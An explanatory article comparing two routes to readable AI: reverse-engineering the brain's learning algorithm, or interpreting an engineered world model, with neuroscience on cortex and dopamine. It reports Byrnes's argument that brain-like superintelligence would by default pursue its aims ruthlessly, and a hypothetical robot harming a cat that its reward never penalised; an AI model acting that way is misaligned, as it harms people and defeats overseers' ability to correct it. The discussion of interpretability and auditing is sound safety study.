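# Brain-like AGI and transparent world models: is it easier to reverse-engineer human learning or to build and interpret a model of the world?

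## What is being compared?

Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI with general human-level ability that uses the brain's main principles of learning and thinking without copying any particular brain. A world model is the part of a natural or artificial system that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen next, including what will happen if the system takes some action. Some researchers expect an AI that learned as the brain does to form compact, human-like concepts, which would let people inspect and check its world model. Others think such a model would be unreadable, or that the brain's way of learning is so hard to recover that engineers would do better to build their own system and study that. AI safety researchers care which view is right because they want to know what a powerful system predicts will happen before it acts.

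The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. The comparison between copying the brain and building a readable model is much newer. Few people have made it directly, and they have done so mostly in forum posts and comments. One comment thread from February 2026 sets out the disagreement more plainly than any longer piece.

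### The exchange of February 2026

Steven Byrnes researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, focusing on how the brain's algorithms work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built on the brain's principles will by default pursue its aims with no regard for anyone. A commenter, Valentin Forch, shared the worry about agents that learn everything from reward, but thought people could also reach human-level AI by combining brain-like perception with classical planning, in which hand-written algorithms explicitly search over possible actions.

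Forch argued that people owe their advantage over current machines to perception and a talent for abstraction, which he considered mostly an extension of perception. In closed games with clear rules, the program AlphaZero already beats all human players. He concluded that the planning algorithms exist but lack a good hierarchy of abstract states to search over. Once training has produced that hierarchy, engineers could discard the part of the system that chooses actions, keep the perception module as a world model, and query it with the planner. They would still have to make the system's concepts intelligible, but they would no longer have to give an agent the right goals.

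Byrnes objected that human competence depends throughout on reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning what to do from a reward signal. A mathematician whose proof strategy fails is less likely to try it on the next similar problem, and Byrnes counts this as RL. He also expected the world model to contain millions of unlabelled concepts. Forch conceded that the model would not be easy to understand, but still thought it would be easier than a world model combined with a network that chooses actions. Byrnes replied that being easier might not be enough, since a 100-kilometre asteroid is easier to survive than a 150-kilometre one but would still kill everybody. He thought that reading the model would be a huge research project at best, and that a useful system would go on learning, so the researchers would have to keep stopping and restarting it while a rival firm ran 100,000 copies at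 full speed.

To this Forch replied that reverse-engineering the brain's learning algorithms and scaling them to superintelligence is much harder than doing mechanistic interpretability on a world model that is more compact than today's leading language models and aligned with the human mind. (Mechanistic interpretability means working out, from a trained network's internal activity and weights, what it represents and computes.)

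The comparison is uneven because Byrnes covers a whole project, from neuroscience to a superintelligent machine, while Forch covers only the last step of one. Forch assumes that a world model already exists, is compact and matches human concepts, and getting such a model would take a good deal of luck. Scaling is also less of a concern for Byrnes than for Forch. Byrnes thinks that anyone who can build an AI to do what a smart adult does over months and years is at most a year or two from superintelligence, because they could run a million copies that think fast and share what they learn.

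In his last reply, Forch was optimistic about interpreting the model because he expected it to have only a few high-level states active at any moment, far fewer than a hundred, much as a person can imagine only a few things at once. He guessed that decoding these states would be easier than the AI company Anthropic's current interpretability work. He based this on an intuition about human imagination and offered no measurements to support it.

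### The terms, applied to a household robot

Take a robot that clears tables and washes up in a family's home. Its learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the robot in response to experience. A wet glass slips from the gripper, and the algorithm adjusts some internal connections so that the next grip is firmer. The learned model is whatever has built up after a year of this: the weights, the connections, and the concepts of glass and slipperiness, if the robot has formed any. Write *M* for the learned model at some moment, *e* for the next experience and *L* for the learning algorithm. The learned model afterwards is then

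*M*′ = *L*(*M*, *e*).

*L* might fit on a few pages of code, while *M* might be billions of numbers. A robot of the same make in the house next door would end up with different numbers. Engineers call it continual learning when the robot keeps applying *L* while it works.

The world model is the part of *M* that takes a situation and an action and predicts what will happen. For example, it represents the glass near the table's edge and predicts that the glass will fall if the arm swings left. The policy is the rule or network that takes a situation and picks an action. Reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. The designers might make it go up when the table is clear and down when something breaks, but *L* itself doesn't determine what earns reward. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes describes a slot for the reward function in the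 source code of any future brain-like AGI, where programmers can put whatever they want, and adds that no one yet knows what to put there to get an AI that cares whether people live or die.

Byrnes finds the same division in the brain. His "learning subsystem" consists of the parts that learn within a lifetime, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. His "steering subsystem" consists of largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply rewards and reflexes. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, calls this account a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature, but his praise is not fully independent, since he is among the collaborators and test-readers Byrnes thanks in print.

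RL is model-based when the system also plans with a world model, as when the robot compares three ways of carrying a tray before it moves an arm. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be more or less a system of this type, with an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates how well things are going. In the thread, Forch plays RL down and Byrnes calls it indispensable, partly because they use the term differently, as Byrnes noticed. Byrnes counts temporal-difference learning as RL, while Forch counts it among the classical methods. This kind of learning corrects each estimate of how well things are going using the next estimate. Forch later agreed that a cortex-like algorithm needs some RL to be useful, provided that RL includes methods like temporal-difference learning, but he still held that engineers could detach the world model from it whenever they liked.

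A world model is transparent if people can read its parts and check what they mean. In the robot's case, a technician could find the part that represents a cat asleep on a chair, confirm that it becomes active for cats but not cushions, and look up what the robot predicts will happen if it sets the laundry basket down there. Representational alignment, the similarity between the system's concepts and people's, makes the technician's job easier but does not imply shared goals. A robot could tell cats from cushions as well as anyone in the family and still put the basket on the cat if its reward had never penalized doing so.

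### Four different tasks

Talk of "understanding" a brain-like system, or of "building" an understandable one, can refer to any of four jobs.

One project is to recover the brain's learning algorithm, *L*, or enough of it to reproduce the brain's abilities. This does not require knowing what any brain has learned. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes called understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain completely. He likened it to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a standard kind of image-recognition network. A student can train one in an afternoon without knowing what most of its units respond to.

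Interpreting what such an algorithm has learned is a different task from obtaining *L*. The robot's owner could have all the source code and still not know which of the billions of numbers in *M* relate to the cat. Byrnes's millions of unlabelled concepts and Forch's hope for a compact, human-like model both concern interpretation. Both writers argue by analogy, because nobody has built a brain-like learner of human ability for them to examine.

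Engineers could also build a readable model directly, by writing down the objects and rules themselves. The difficulty is covering enough of the world. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, could answer whether a pyramid can support a block because its designer had given it a small world of blocks on a table. According to Quanta Magazine, such handcrafted models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on world models altogether. The robot's programmers would have to write down wet glasses, cats and eventually a toddler. Forch's proposal is only partly handwritten. People write the planner and can follow its tree search step by step, but the world model it searches is learned in training and still has to be interpreted.

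The remaining job is to interpret today's networks, above all large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. Forch was comparing against this job when he guessed that a brain-like model would be easier to read. Findings about LLMs may not hold for brain-like systems, because the learning algorithm is different. Byrnes holds that LLMs get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, which he thinks brains do not do in the same sense. LLMs may also contain less of a world model to find. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers who look for one tend to find "bags of heuristics", or many disconnected rules of thumb. For example, researchers from Harvard and MIT studied a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked a random 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed, whereas a system with a consistent street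 map could have found detours. Such a network may be hard to read partly because it contains no single map. If so, a brain-like model could still be easier to read, as Forch hopes, but this is not evidence that it would be.

### How the positions cross

Byrnes and Forch don't fit neatly as advocates of reverse-engineering the brain and engineered transparency, respectively, though it would be natural to read them that way.

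In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of that year, Byrnes describes the "secret sauce" of human intelligence as a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex. He writes that nobody knows how it works today, but someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his introductory series, he considers it plausible that this could happen within a decade or two, though it could take longer. He is unhappy about this forecast and lists it under the heading of his threat model. In the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he says that people are very likely to end up with brain-like AGI "for better or worse". He does not want the cortex reverse-engineered. His 2024 review explains that he has instead tried to reverse-engineer human social instincts, in the hope that whoever finds the algorithm will have a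 better reward function to use with it. He also denies that the resulting system would be readable.

Forch expects a readable product, and in the same thread he favoured a collective embargo on superintelligence research. But his plan starts from brain-like perception, which he says no one has. Byrnes places the secret of human intelligence in the cortex and thalamus, while Forch places it in perception and abstraction, and Byrnes remarked that they seemed to agree on this. If so, Forch's plan faces many of the problems he sees in reverse-engineering human learning.

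He could reduce the work in two ways. Because he wants only human-level ability, he can skip the scaling to superintelligence, although Byrnes estimates that this saves only a year or two. Or engineers might make perception as robust as a human's without copying the cortex. That could take far less work, but it weakens the case for readability, because likeness to the brain was a large part of the reason to expect human-like concepts.

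Byrnes and Forch also have different reasons to care about difficulty. Byrnes cares because it affects how soon other people will build something dangerous, and Forch cares because it affects which project is worth attempting. A discovery that the cortex runs on a simple algorithm would bring the outcome Byrnes fears closer, and it would also give Forch the perception module he needs.

### Three tests

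The choice between the routes therefore depends on more than which is easier. Each has to face three tests.

Whether the brain's learning algorithm can be reverse-engineered is a question about neuroscience and about machines that borrow from it. Building a world model directly depends on whether anyone can get from SHRDLU's tabletop of simulated blocks to a real setting such as a kitchen. Most of the evidence comes from neuroscientists trying to explain brains and engineers trying to improve performance, so its implications for this comparison have to be inferred.

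Can people read the result? The technician with the cat is the simple case, and Byrnes makes the test harder by adding speed. He estimates that a person consults and edits their world model perhaps five times a second. Human inspectors who checked every step of an AI working at that pace would slow it down by orders of magnitude. Forch would audit the policy once, for as long as that takes, and then let it run. This avoids the slowdown but doesn't settle what happens when the robot keeps learning after the audit.

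A further question is whether readability makes a capable system safer. SHRDLU was readable, but it was too limited to be dangerous. In the thread, Byrnes described the LLMs of the time as basically safe, at least with regard to extinction, so he saw little benefit in a scheme that would work only on weak systems. He asked what Forch's system could do that might cause or prevent a catastrophe. Forch said he could offer little beyond self-driving vehicles and other robots, though he thought the stakes there were high enough. For safety, he proposed running a suspect policy inside the world model to see whether disaster follows, which works only if people can recognise a disaster as the model represents it.

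## Why might the brain's learning algorithm be simple enough to copy?

Byrnes thinks people could work out the brain's learning algorithm because most of the brain starts life with nothing useful in it. If he is right, most of the detail in an adult brain comes from experience, and an engineer would only have to reproduce the procedure that turns experience into knowledge. He also thinks roughly the same procedure runs throughout the cortex, so someone who worked it out in one area would already understand much of how the other areas learn.

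### Learning from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022, last revised in January 2026), Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its early signals help the animal no more often than chance and it becomes useful only by learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights is similar, and so is a new flash drive, which holds no useful information until someone stores some on it. His example for neuroscientists is the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, because the ability to recall memories doesn't help an animal that has none yet. He suggests thinking of the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum as memory systems in the same sense, though some of them are far more elaborate.

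These parts make up Byrnes's learning subsystem and take up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex and striatum account for about 80% of the brain and the cerebellum for about 10%. The steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, takes up less than 10% and works from birth. The boundary is approximate. In July 2024 Byrnes removed the pallidum, a smaller structure, from the learning subsystem, and he wouldn't be surprised by other minor exceptions.

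Both subsystems process the senses, and Byrnes explains why in *Two subsystems*. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. A brainstem circuit detects the shape and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex could not do this at birth. It might eventually learn to represent expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, and therefore cannot connect those neurons to the escape circuit. The steering subsystem's rewards differ between species. Byrnes imagines a human brainstem that rewards high social status and a squirrel brainstem that rewards burying nuts, with broadly similar learning algorithms in both animals.

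Learning from scratch is compatible with a lot of innate design. Genes can fix the rules by which connections change, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes accepts that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still meet his definition of learning from scratch. A builder who accepts the hypothesis can ignore what an adult brain has learned, but still has to find out how much innate design there is to copy.

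Byrnes points to newborns as evidence. If the cortex is useless at first, whatever a newborn does well must come from the brainstem and hypothalamus. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. He admits that such evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. And a three-month-old has already been awake for some 4 million seconds, so a skill at that age may be learned.

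Byrnes's confidence comes mostly from years of trying to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and repeatedly finding explanations that satisfy him. Others have reason to give this less weight than he does, because a framework that allows many kinds of innate settings can fit many facts. He is unsure how mainstream the hypothesis is, and says that few neuroscientists ask the question explicitly.

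### The repeated structure of the cortex

In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex is more or less one arrangement of neurons repeated many times. If this idea, called cortical uniformity, is right, a builder has less to copy. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes counts 2 million "columns" or 200 million "minicolumns", depending on whom one asks.

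Cortical uniformity is surprising because different parts of the adult cortex handle vision, language, movement and planning. Learning from scratch would explain how similar tissue can do such different work. Engineers already train one type of network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music or robot commands, and the results differ because the training data and signals differ. Byrnes says he can't see how anyone could make sense of the brain while accepting cortical uniformity and rejecting learning from scratch.

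He also points out that most of the human cortex has about six layers and some older parts have three, with fairly continuous gradations between them. An engineer can gradually shrink some of a neural network's layers to nothing and it will still learn at every stage, but nobody could gradually turn a sorting program into one that solves logic puzzles and keep it useful throughout. This suggests that the three-layered and six-layered regions run variants of one algorithm, although gradual changes in anatomy need not mean gradual changes in what the tissue computes.

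### What a builder would need to know

Byrnes's comparison with training an image network depends on the training procedure being much simpler than the network it produces. OpenAI once published pictures of what thousands of individual units in such networks respond to, and their variety is bewildering. No engineer designed these responses. Engineers wrote a comparatively simple procedure, gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and the responses developed through training.

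In an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes applies this to the brain by comparing it to a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The human genome corresponds to the code repository for training and running the player, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained player.

The same essay gives a reason to expect that people can write the code. Automated search works best for finding algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to design, such as the rules for telling trucks from cars in a photograph. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute, often running for weeks on a large cluster, and the ones in use rest on simple principles such as "things are often composed of other things". People invented all the familiar ones, but these may not be a fair sample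 of what evolution could find, because they include only algorithms that people were able to invent.

In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone divides the problem differently, into the architecture (how a network builds complex patterns out of simple ones), the learning rule (how the network changes in response to errors) and the training signal (what defines an error or a success). For the household robot, the architecture and learning rule belong to *L*, while the training signal arrives with each experience *e*. In a brain, the learning subsystem has the architecture and learning rule, and the steering subsystem supplies the training signals.

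He considers architecture and learning rules "substantially mastered by modern AI" and training signals "deeply underexplored". Byrnes thinks the main gap is in our knowledge of the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he writes that there are dozens of theories about what its layers do, but they contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toys. He points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that does everything the cortex does.

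Marblestone is judging AI's methods and Byrnes is judging knowledge of the brain, which Marblestone also calls "primitive", so they are partly talking about different things. But the difference affects what a builder should look for. If today's architectures and learning rules are good enough, neuroscience can still contribute mainly training signals, whereas if Byrnes is right, the main discovery has yet to be made.

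Byrnes expects it to be fairly easy to design the training signals that make a system capable, as opposed to safe. He thinks the system would probably need a drive towards curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps something that directs its attention to human speech and activity. Writing a program that recognises speech well enough for this is trivial with current tools. The builder could leave out hunger and the fear of spiders, and Byrnes thinks social instincts could be left out too, because high-functioning sociopaths reason and plan well without the usual ones. Whether such instincts could give a machine good values is a separate question. He doesn't claim to know everything that is required, and says the work could take a couple of tries or turn out to be very hard.

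### How much fits in a genome?

The size of the genome limits how much of the brain's design can be innate. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Giving each of the brain's fewer than 100 billion neurons a unique number takes 37 bits per neuron.

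| What the genome would have to list | Bits needed | Compared with the genome's 6 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| One bit for each of the 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum | 50 billion | about 8 times as many |
| One bit for each synapse, such as "strong" or "weak" | 100 trillion | about 17,000 times as many |
| The neuron that each synapse connects to | 3,700 trillion | about 600,000 times as many |

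The genome also has to encode the rest of the body, which leaves even less room for details of the brain's wiring. It therefore can't specify most synapses one by one.

This does not show that the synapses start out random. A short rule such as "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" can produce any amount of orderly wiring, and more elaborate rules could produce circuits that work before any learning. Byrnes has a separate argument for randomness, based on the granule cells. These tiny neurons appear to combine incoming signals in a great many ways, some of which will happen to be useful to the cells further on. He thinks chance determines which nearby signals each granule cell receives. Similar cells are wired differently even in genetically identical fruit flies. The cells further on would then have to learn which combinations are worth using.

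That argument is most persuasive for the cerebellum and for flies. Many areas of the cortex have granule cells too, but not all. But Byrnes thinks an AGI could do without a cerebellum, because people can live independently and hold down a job without one.

An algorithm can fit in the genome's 0.75 gigabytes without being simple. At 50 bytes a line, that space would hold 15 million lines of code. If only 1% of that described how the cortex learns, a team would still have to recover 150,000 lines without access to the original program. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because a genome does not closely resemble source code.

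Byrnes relies on other observations to argue that an algorithm small enough for the genome is also simple. One is that people invented quantum mechanics, which has no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. He can see how a learner that relies on very general regularities might invent it, but not how a collection of special-purpose mechanisms would. This is a good reason to think the algorithm is general, but a general algorithm can still have many parts. It also took many people with a large scientific culture to produce quantum mechanics.

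Byrnes also notes how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The cortex, striatum and some neighbouring tissue make up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's, which suggests to him that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged learning subsystem. If much of the difference between people and chimpanzees is the size of this subsystem, the last step to human intelligence may have needed few changes to the algorithm. But the algorithm they share could still be intricate. Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates had a simpler version half a billion years ago, and evolution could have been adding to it ever since.

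### Innate structure

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, drew a different conclusion from much the same arithmetic. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must hold compressed rules for making them. These rules give an animal enough structure at birth to learn very quickly.

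Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might be wildly different from the brainstem when it comes to learning. If we consider the two separately, a newborn animal's skills count against learning from scratch only when they come from the cortex. Byrnes replies similarly to psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that people have separate evolved mechanisms for language, intuitive physics and so on. He thinks this is a good approach to the hypothalamus and brainstem but a poor one to the cortex.

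This deals with behaviour that an animal shows at birth, but Zador's point about the speed of learning is harder to answer. The cortex's wiring rules might give it a head start that random connections would not. Neurons in the visual cortex of young animals respond to edges at particular angles even if the animals have never seen anything. Byrnes can allow for this, because learning may begin before birth, and the retina produces waves of activity before the eyes open that could serve as practice data. But the brain is still growing at that stage, so there is no clear boundary between construction and learning. An engineer can perhaps ignore when learning starts, but the project still depends on whether a program can begin with random weights, do what the cortex does and learn about as fast.

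Whether the brain's learning algorithm is simple enough to copy depends partly on the assumptions built into it. A learner with no built-in assumptions would need far more experience than any child gets. Standard image networks learn faster than less structured ones because their design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Byrnes agrees that the cortex must have assumptions of this kind. They are compatible with learning from scratch, since an image network still starts with random weights. But copying the algorithm means copying all the assumptions that make the cortex learn quickly, and nobody knows how many there are.

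### Differences between regions

Regions of the cortex differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and their connections to other regions, and Byrnes knows of nobody who thinks the cortex is literally uniform. He cites Glasser and colleagues, who distinguished 180 areas in 2016. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings that engineers choose when they use one learning algorithm for several purposes.

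He has three reasons for not worrying much about them. Researchers can take many of the details from the neuroscience literature rather than invent them. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, so some of the specialisation can't be essential. He also says that his overall argument does not depend on cortical uniformity. This last claim seems too strong. If the cortex ran 50,000 different algorithms, it would still learn from scratch, but nobody could copy it in a decade or two.

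The literature will probably also help more with some settings than with others. Anatomists can publish which brain areas connect to which, and wiring maps of whole brains may eventually add much more. But these maps wouldn't directly show how quickly a synapse changes or what makes it change.

Evidence on cell types supports Byrnes to some extent. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution put most of its detailed, species-specific design into the steering subsystem and left the cortex more generic. But the number of cell types is only a rough guide to an algorithm's complexity, and Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details".

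### The dispute over innate drives

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, agrees with Byrnes that the brain has a powerful general learning algorithm, but they disagree about the reward signals that train it. Cannell thinks most of what people want comes from a few general drives, chiefly to gain useful information and to keep their options open. Byrnes expects a larger number of specific drives.

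Cannell and Byrnes disagreed about why people like pictures of landscapes with water and scattered trees. Cannell explained this by the value of the information such a view offers. Byrnes thought a simple calculation in the brainstem makes some scenes pleasant, because an animal can die before it learns by trial and error which places are dangerous. The calculation would be too crude to detect water or trees as such. The brainstem's supposed face detector is similarly crude and responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. They disagreed about social status in a similar way. Cannell thought children learn to seek it because influencing their parents is so useful, whereas Byrnes strongly believed that people have an innate drive for it.

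Neither Byrnes nor Cannell had the evidence to settle the matter, but they disagree less than it seems. Byrnes suggested that a full description of a person's reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and Cannell called this reasonable. Writing that much is manageable, though working out what to write could still be a large research project. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants a capable machine, because Byrnes thinks most of these drives are unnecessary for intelligence.

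### How long might it take?

Byrnes has published several loose estimates of when brain-like AGI might arrive. In his 2022 post on Cannell, he guessed that the missing ideas about algorithms would take 5 to 30 years, and that researchers would need another 5 to 10 years to work out the kinks and train the system, which puts brain-like AGI between 2032 and 2062. In *Foom & Doom 1* he wrote "probably 5–25 years". When he revised *Two subsystems* in January 2026, he gave the same range for superintelligent brain-like AGI, which would mean 2031 to 2051, and added that it might be sooner or later. Since 2022, the near end of his range has hardly changed, while the far end has moved about a decade earlier. One difference is that he now allows only a couple of years for the engineering that follows the discovery.

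So most of the uncertainty is about the discovery itself. Byrnes does not rule out either 5 years or 100 for reverse-engineering the learning subsystem alone. He thinks it could be quick because the algorithm should be fairly simple, a minimal steering subsystem may be easy to build, and people are already working on the problem. But he acknowledges that they have worked on it for decades and spent billions of dollars without success.

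Byrnes answers that simple ideas can take a long time to find. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, an efficient way of reasoning with probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes can't see why nobody had done so in 1962. This is a fair explanation of the failure so far, but it also implies that a small genome, which limits how much there is to discover, gives little idea of when anyone will discover it.

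Cannell was more confident, giving a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He thinks the necessary algorithms will follow once many groups have enough computing power, because "ideas are cheap, hardware is not". Byrnes suspects that Cannell also sees a closer resemblance between the brain's algorithms and today's deep learning. A reader's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* quoted the researcher Beren Millidge expressing a similar view, that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, much less remains to be reverse-engineered than Byrnes supposes. Byrnes declines to argue the point in public because he thinks the details would help people build AGI before they know how to make it safe. Others therefore can't check his most specific reasons, though he says he has little more to go on than "wild guessing".

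Once a brain-like system does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, whereas the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. His main reason is again that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* did not find his arguments for this compelling. Simplicity alone doesn't guarantee such fast progress, since even an algorithm that fits on a few pages could need years of adjustment before it works well.

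## How much of that algorithm has neuroscience recovered?

Neuroscientists have found one part of the brain's learning algorithm that they can write as an equation and compare with recordings from individual neurons. That part concerns reward, and two groups of researchers still disagree about which equation is right. For the cortex, where Byrnes expects the main discovery, several candidate rules work in simulation, but nobody has confirmed any of them in an animal.

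### Dopamine and surprise

Some neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into the striatum and other areas. Researchers recorded from these neurons with electrodes in monkeys' brains. The neurons fired when the monkeys got an unexpected squirt of fruit juice, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The researchers then taught the monkeys that a tone or light came before the juice. After training, the neurons fired at the tone or light and no longer at the juice. If the juice failed to come, they went quiet at about the time it was due.

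Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, linked this pattern to temporal-difference (TD) learning. At each moment a TD learner computes an error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the current situation, or state, and *s*′ is the next one. *V*(*s*) is the learner's estimate of future reward from *s*, and *r* is any reward it receives on the way to *s*′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner raises *V*(*s*) when δ is positive, which means things have gone better than expected, and lowers it when δ is negative.

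Suppose a light comes on at random times, juice worth 1 follows a moment later, and nothing of value follows the juice. Let γ be 0.9, and let the learner move its estimate halfway towards the right answer on each trial. The moment before the light is worth about 0 throughout, because no cue predicts the light.

| Trial | *V*(light) at the start | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due |
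|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many trials, with no juice | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |

The error changes as the firing did, moving from the juice to the light and becoming negative when the juice doesn't come. In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998), Hollerman and Schultz followed the change while monkeys were still learning and found that the neurons' response to juice depended on how predictable the juice had become.

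According to The Transmitter, computer scientists used TD learning to teach a computer backgammon in 1992, five years before the algorithm was linked to dopamine. Neuroscientists recognised it in the brain because somebody had already invented it for machines, so they did not extract it from the brain.

Something similar happened with a later refinement. The equation above learns only the average reward. Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that different dopamine neurons learn different estimates, which together describe the whole range of likely rewards. Suppose a light leads to ten drops of juice half the time and nothing otherwise. A neuron that gives equal weight to good and bad surprises settles on an estimate of 5. If a neuron gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones, its estimate *V* stops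 moving when

½ × 3 × (10 − *V*) = ½ × *V*,

which gives *V* = 7.5. Reversing the weights gives 2.5. If six drops then arrive, the optimistic neuron treats them as a disappointment and the pessimistic one as a pleasant surprise. Dabney and colleagues found this kind of variety among dopamine neurons in mice. Machine-learning researchers had introduced distributional learning a few years earlier because it made artificial agents better.

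According to *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, this version explains dopamine in rodents better than the classic one. The same study found similar variety in the primate anterior cingulate cortex. Some neurons there made more optimistic predictions than others, and these differences correlated with differences in how strongly each neuron responded to good and bad surprises. This extends the account of reward learning into the cortex, but it doesn't explain how the cortex learns to recognise a light or a face.

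### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that the match with TD learning was partly a coincidence. They thought animals mainly look backwards. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal checks its memory for what came before. It then converts the answer into a prediction using Bayes' rule:

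*p*(reward | cue) = *p*(cue | reward) × *p*(reward) / *p*(cue)

For example, if a bell precedes every meal but rings ten times as often as meals arrive, the backward association is 100% and the forward prediction is 10%. In Jeong and colleagues' model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine signals that the cause of the current event is worth learning.

The researchers devised eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. In one test, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, on average 12 seconds apart. TD learning predicts that the response will be largest for the first drops, when they are most surprising, and will decline slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse.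 In another test, the researchers stopped giving the reward that usually followed a sound. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the sound continued to trigger dopamine release long afterwards. A simple TD learner would have reduced the sound's value to zero.

*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter, defends the older theory. It argues that TD learning is a broad family of models and that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple members of it. It also cites an experiment by the author's own group, in which mice ran through a virtual-reality corridor towards a reward. A mouse's dopamine briefly rose when the researchers suddenly teleported it closer to the reward, and briefly fell when they moved it further away. The difference *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) in the equation predicts both changes, but no such signal appeared when the author simulated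 the experiment with ANCCR.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. Mice learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. Some mice then also received free water between trials, while others received the same extra water announced by a different odour. By the usual statistical measure, the original odour became equally less informative for both groups, because the chance of water without it rose from 0 to 50%. A backward-looking measure also gave the same result for both groups. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less in response to the original odour.

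TD learning can explain this because the response to the odour is γ*V*(odour) − *V*(waiting). Free water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. Dopamine roughly followed the same pattern. According to the abstract, the response was unchanged when an odour announced the extra water. According to the results section, it fell less than with free water, but the fall was still statistically significant, in a group of five mice.

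The explanation also depends on how the mouse divides its experience into states. A TD model with no states for the time between trials predicts no change in either group, while one in which the mouse keeps perfect track of the time since the last trial predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues matched the data with a set of states they designed by hand, and a neural network trained on TD errors then developed similar states by itself. The equation takes *s* as given, but someone who wanted to copy the brain would need to know how the brain arrives at it. Producing *s* is probably much of what the cortex does.

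Two studies published since then favour ANCCR, though both come from the laboratory that proposed it. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a short tone led to sugar water. The mice needed 94 trials on average to learn this when trials were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. In both cases they learned after about an hour and a half of training, so giving them a tenth as many trials in the same time did not slow their learning.

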